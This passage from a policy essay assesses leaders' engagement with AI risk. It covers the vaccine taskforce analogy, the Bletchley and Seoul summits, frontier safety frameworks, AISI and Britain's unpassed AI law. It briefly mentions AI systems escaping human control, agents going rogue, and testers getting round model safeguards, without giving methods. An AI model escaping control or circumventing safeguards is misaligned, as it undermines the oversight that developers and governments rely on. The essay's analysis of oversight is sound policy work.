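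A second programme in the same government helps somewhat with the counterfactual. In a closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), lawyers contrasted the vaccine programme, which had priority, independence and money, with the slower and more bureaucratic search for drugs. They argued that the slow drug search had left behind people with weak immune systems, who could not benefit from vaccines. The contrast is weaker evidence for a powerful unit with the prime minister's support than it looks, because drugs and vaccines are different scientific problems and the drug effort had a major success of its own. A British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap anti-inflammatory, helped Covid patients, and by March 2021 the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide.

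Several of the taskforce's methods could work for AI. Bingham recruited people who knew the industry, and a government could do the same for frontier AI, provided it manages their conflicts of interest. The taskforce also paid for a range of vaccines before anyone knew which would work, accepting that some would fail. A government could likewise fund several approaches to controlling advanced AI, since nobody knows which will work. Quick access to the prime minister would help with both.

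AI policy lacks other conditions that the taskforce had. The taskforce agreed three objectives with Johnson: to find vaccines for British people as soon as possible, to help the rest of the world get them, and to leave the country better prepared. According to a member's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), it had turned these into detailed six-month goals by 20 June 2020. Everyone could tell from trials whether a vaccine worked, and from nurses' dose counts whether people had received it. Drug companies also wanted to sell what the government wanted to buy, whereas an AI company may not want to delay a model that the government thinks is dangerous.

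Success against AI risk may also be invisible. If no AI system escapes human control by 2035, the precautions may have worked, the danger may never have existed, or it may not have arrived yet. Counting smaller incidents helps a little, but the count will rise when a government makes companies report them, even if AI is becoming safer. It makes more sense to judge earlier steps, such as how many models testers saw before release, how quickly companies fixed the faults testers found, and whether officials could get a company to shut a system down during a drill. None of these proves that a country is safe, but a country whose government fails at all of them is unlikely to be.

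The AI Taskforce's own remit of growth and public services suits the vaccine model better, because hospitals can count waiting times and missed diagnoses. But its launch announcement included no numerical targets or deadlines, which contributed much to the vaccine effort's success in 2020.

### How engagement can make policy worse

A leader's attention speeds up decisions, including mistaken ones. On 4 July 2020, Johnson's government lifted most of England's restrictions despite advice that this was high-risk. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland went more slowly, which made it more likely that later restrictions could be lighter. In AI policy, a law drafted within days of a cyberattack could be so specific to that attack that it doesn't cover the next one. A leader may still be right to move fast, as the delay in March 2020 shows. One safeguard is to set a review date when making the decision.

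Leaders also like to be seen doing something. At 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, ministers said they were "following the science" or something similar. The phrase sounded responsible but misled the public, because ministers also had to weigh the economy, schools and much else. A measure can be binding and still be partly for show. The Independent's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* (2026) reports Hallett's finding that compulsory vaccination for care workers was a "political" decision, "not led by clinical advice". Ministers announced it in June 2021, dropped a plan to extend it and eventually revoked it. The requirement probably made some people more hesitant about vaccines, according to Triggle and Reed's *Vaccines a huge success, but public trust must be earned*.

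Relying on one person is dangerous even when that person is well placed to know. Early in the pandemic, Matt Hancock, the health secretary, assured Downing Street that his department was managing the crisis well. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* quotes the Inquiry's conclusion that these assurances were unjustified. A trusted adviser on AI could make the same mistake, for example by wrongly telling a prime minister that a company's safeguards are adequate. Advisers can also do harm by discouraging other people from speaking up. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, blamed Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings for most of the toxic culture at the centre of government, which made advice and decisions worse.

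When a leader loses interest, the damage may not show for years. Northern Ireland set up its Public Health Agency in 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic. Officials warned in 2017 and 2018 that it was losing staff and expertise. In February 2020 a senior medical officer noted that it had less capacity than during swine flu, and within weeks it was struggling to report daily deaths reliably. Britain could repeat this with vaccines. Its vaccine taskforce was temporary, and the taskforce's functions later passed to a health agency and the business department. Hallett warned in April 2026 that the country must not let the capability wither. An AI testing body would be especially vulnerable, because people could take a few quiet years as proof that it isn't needed.

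An issue that becomes attached to one leader or party can also lose the support it needs. In Northern Ireland, where rival parties share power, political disputes over Covid restrictions led to what the Inquiry called chaotic decision-making. In October 2020 ministers imposed a four-week lockdown although scientists had advised six weeks. Those ministers already agreed that they had to do something about the virus, whereas American politicians don't yet agree that they have to do something about AI risk. A president who campaigns hard on AI risk may win over some of their own party while persuading the other that the danger is a partisan invention, and would then find it harder to pass a law that lasts beyond their presidency.

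## What has leaders' engagement with AI risk produced, and what has lasted?

The Bletchley summit, AISI, Joe Biden's executive order and Britain's promise of a law on frontier AI all date from 2023 or 2024, long enough ago to see whether governments delivered them, whether they lasted and whether they changed anything. The Manchester Compact is too new to judge. Any account of what would have happened without the leaders' involvement is a guess.

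### Bletchley

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak brought together about 150 representatives of governments, AI companies and the research community at Bletchley Park (UK government, 2023). They produced a declaration, an agreement on testing and plans for a scientific report.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. They promised to share evidence, support research and meet again, but did not commit to passing any laws. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The warning has had little visible effect on what governments do, and the later summits in Paris and New Delhi were mostly about investment and access.

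Ten of those countries and the EU, but not China, also reached an agreement on testing with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) uses much softer wording. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and they expect to see that outsiders evaluate models developed in their own countries. They also plan to share the results with countries where people will use those models. The agreement therefore did not give Britain a right to test American models.

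Sunak modelled the scientific report on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. Countries promised to nominate experts, and Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair the first report. His team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The report gives governments without a testing institute a free summary of the evidence. Its effect on policy is harder to see, partly because AI has no equivalent of the UN emissions negotiations that the IPCC's reports feed into.

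The idea of an AI summit predated Sunak. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit, to be held in London by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Boris Johnson wondered about "pink-eyed terminators" in a 2019 speech to the UN, but no policy immediately followed. Nothing came of the Lords' proposal until a prime minister adopted it, though by then ChatGPT had also made the subject far more urgent.

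The G7 was already writing a voluntary code for AI companies in 2023, so Western governments would probably have issued some joint statement that year even without Sunak. China probably wouldn't have signed it, and the scientific report would have come later or not at all.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The companies agreed to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risks and to explain what they would do if a model reached or passed them. If they couldn't reduce a risk enough, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit in February 2025.

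By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which then listed 11, names Mistral, Nvidia and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI among those that had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The published frameworks commit companies to rather little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to unsolved technical problems. For example, seven companies scored zero on involving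 internal auditors, which large companies already know how to do.

Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, which lets them decide later whether to take those steps. Safeguards against loss of control were mostly plans for research. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores are natural in such a young field. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do.

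Some of this would have happened anyway. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released detailed policies before they signed. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would probably have written something by 2025 to comply with European law. It is only a guess, but the summit probably led those three companies to publish some months earlier, and made the most difference to companies such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which had less reason to write a framework.

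### Did the summits neglect present harms?

Some critics thought Sunak had chosen the wrong subject. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, of a pro-technology think tank, called his emphasis on existential risk "expedient but misguided" because it could slow the adoption of useful AI, according to IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. According to SCL's summary of a Lords committee report on language models, the committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract ministers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse images and disinformation. But it also said catastrophe couldn't be ruled out and called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk models, which is more than the summit produced.

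Trade unions and digital rights groups complained instead that the summit gave AI companies a platform and left out the people AI already affects. The UK government's own publicity partly supports them. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, issued on the last day of the summit, quotes senior people from seven AI companies praising the new institute, but nobody from a union, consumer group or rights organisation.

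The government could reply that it couldn't have arranged any testing without the companies, because only they had the models. Civil society groups did attend the first day's discussions, and the declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness. But mentioning these harms required nothing of the government, while the money and the new institute were mainly for frontier AI. A government witness conceded to a UK parliamentary committee that much of what officials said had been about safety because so much effort was going into the institute and the summit. The witness wished they could "talk with equal emphasis about safety and innovation".

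Present harms and future risks have since become harder to separate. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as caught between the two and cites a false intelligence report produced with AI that could have led to military escalation. A government that can test whether AI systems are reliable would be better prepared for both.

### AISI's record

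AISI is the summit's most substantial legacy. Sunak announced it on 2 November 2023, making the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. It was meant to prevent surprise from sudden advances in AI, and its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of human control. Sunak promised funding for the rest of the decade.

In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would not focus on bias, though loss of control remained part of its work. The first grants under the new name, worth £5 million in total, were partly for research into how people can monitor AI systems and intervene, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Andy Burnham then moved AISI to the centre of government.

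AISI's funding has grown throughout. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year. Burnham's government gave it another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, nearly two years' spending at that rate. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

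Kanishka Narayan told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government refuses to say which models AISI tests, so it's difficult to tell what share of frontier models this represents. AISI also can't make a company fix what it finds. In June a member of the Lords said that AISI's testers had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, some of which could have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or stop a release. A minister confirmed that the tests had taken place (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

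On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

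Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI might not get either company's next models. The White House reportedly wanted American officials to test them first. That would fit the Bletchley agreement if the Americans then shared their results, but AISI's access would depend on the American government as well as on the companies. The United States had already shown in June that it could block British access, when it briefly barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

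AISI has lasted, but its effect is easier to see on ministers than on companies. Burnham drew much of his case for action from its letter of November 2026. Without Sunak, Britain would probably have had a small team of testers inside a department, with ordinary civil service pay and little chance of seeing a model before release.

### The American counterpart

The American testing institute has had less steady support. Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the same week as AISI. In June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role had hardly changed. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say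 "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre's name changed again.

The centre's budget has been $10 million in each of the past three financial years, including the last full one under Biden, so Trump didn't cut it. Members of both parties want it to have more. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee unanimously backed a bill to put the centre into law with $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks it needs about $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that it needs more. The centre has survived a change of president, two changes of name and the repeal of the order under which Biden's administration created it, but it has never had the money to do what AISI does.

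### Biden's executive order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government if they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times outside researchers' estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

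The order was an administrative success. On its first anniversary, the White House said agencies had completed all of the more than 100 tasks due by then, though this was the government's own count and many of the tasks were to write guidance or reports. The Commerce Department began demanding information from developers early in 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

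The parts of Biden's executive order on AI that lasted were mostly those that no longer depended on it. Agencies kept the chief AI officers whom Biden's staff had introduced, and the testing institute continued under a new name. California and New York use the order's computing threshold in their laws on frontier AI. The federal reporting requirement ended, and Trump's June 2026 order encourages companies to share their models early but does not require it.

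It is harder to say whether the order made AI safer. Companies were already doing some of what Biden wanted, since seven had made voluntary promises to the White House three months earlier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that MIT Technology Review checked on the companies a year after those promises and found they had taken steps on red-teaming and on watermarking AI-made content.

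At a guess, without Biden the federal standards agency would have kept publishing voluntary guidance, as it had since before ChatGPT, and a testing institute might have followed a year or two later. There would almost certainly have been no duty to report, because Congress wasn't close to passing one.

### Britain's missing law

Starmer's government repeated its manifesto promise in the King's Speech of July 2024, the list of laws it planned for the coming session, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* reports that the government was supposed to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024, and later to hold a consultation in autumn 2025, but neither appeared. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, included no AI bill.

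Burnham's ministers have given various reasons for waiting. At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer quoted by Breese, said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a company that trains on their work without permission, but that is not the same as a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train in America and sell in Britain, which are the ones most British people use.

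Burnham told MPs on 30 November that governments should agree on international principles before Britain passes its own law. He set no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Two weeks earlier, MPs had argued for more urgency. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right to see a model, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a release. The committee wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

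The government may get some of these powers through its cyber security bill. On 19 October it proposed an amendment that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and punish companies that refuse, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Ministers would still have to consult the industry and write detailed rules. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such a wide power, and Burnham accepted that the bill doesn't fully deal with AI.

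California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI since Labour first made its promise or shortly before.

| | Britain | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Labour's manifesto | A state senator | Two state legislators | European Commission |
| Became law | No bill yet | September 2025 | December 2025 | 2024 |
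| Main duties on frontier developers | None | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Assess and reduce the gravest risks |
| Largest fine | – | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

National leaders did little to bring these laws about, and sometimes resisted them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before most heads of government took an interest in frontier AI. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, the French, German and Italian governments argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The EU still agreed on binding rules a month later. In the United States, Trump has tried to override state laws. Governors had more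 influence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked experts for advice and signed SB 53 a year later.

The places differ in other ways too, so this may not mean that leaders' attention is no use for making laws. California is home to most of the companies, and the EU is a market they can't easily abandon. Ritchie and colleagues think Britain lacks that kind of power. A British government might reasonably prefer keeping the companies' goodwill, and with it AISI's access to their models, to passing a law. That argument weakened in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model even though Britain had passed no law.

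Regulation can also delay new models. GovAI, whose research Smith cites, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no law on frontier AI, so its 7% must be due to other rules or commercial decisions. If Britain and the EU are otherwise similar, the AI Act can account for at most the four-point difference, and probably less, because the EU has other strict rules for technology companies.

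The laws also build partly on the summits. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul and fines them for breaking it, though Stelling and colleagues say it's unclear what would count as breaking it. In the EU, companies can show they are obeying the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A framework full of phrases like "may consider" is hard to enforce, so the laws could have the same weaknesses as the voluntary promises.

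Summits suit leaders because a prime minister can call one and announce the results within months, whereas the AI Act took more than three years and met opposition. But a frontier AI law needs the head of government's support more in Britain than in California, because the British government controls most of Parliament's time. Sunak chose not to legislate, and Starmer focused on growth. If Starmer had put as much effort into the promised law as into the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Britain would probably have a modest law by now, perhaps one like SB 53, though this is a guess. If Burnham waits for the G20 to sign his compact in November 2027, a British law is unlikely before 2028, four years after Labour promised it.
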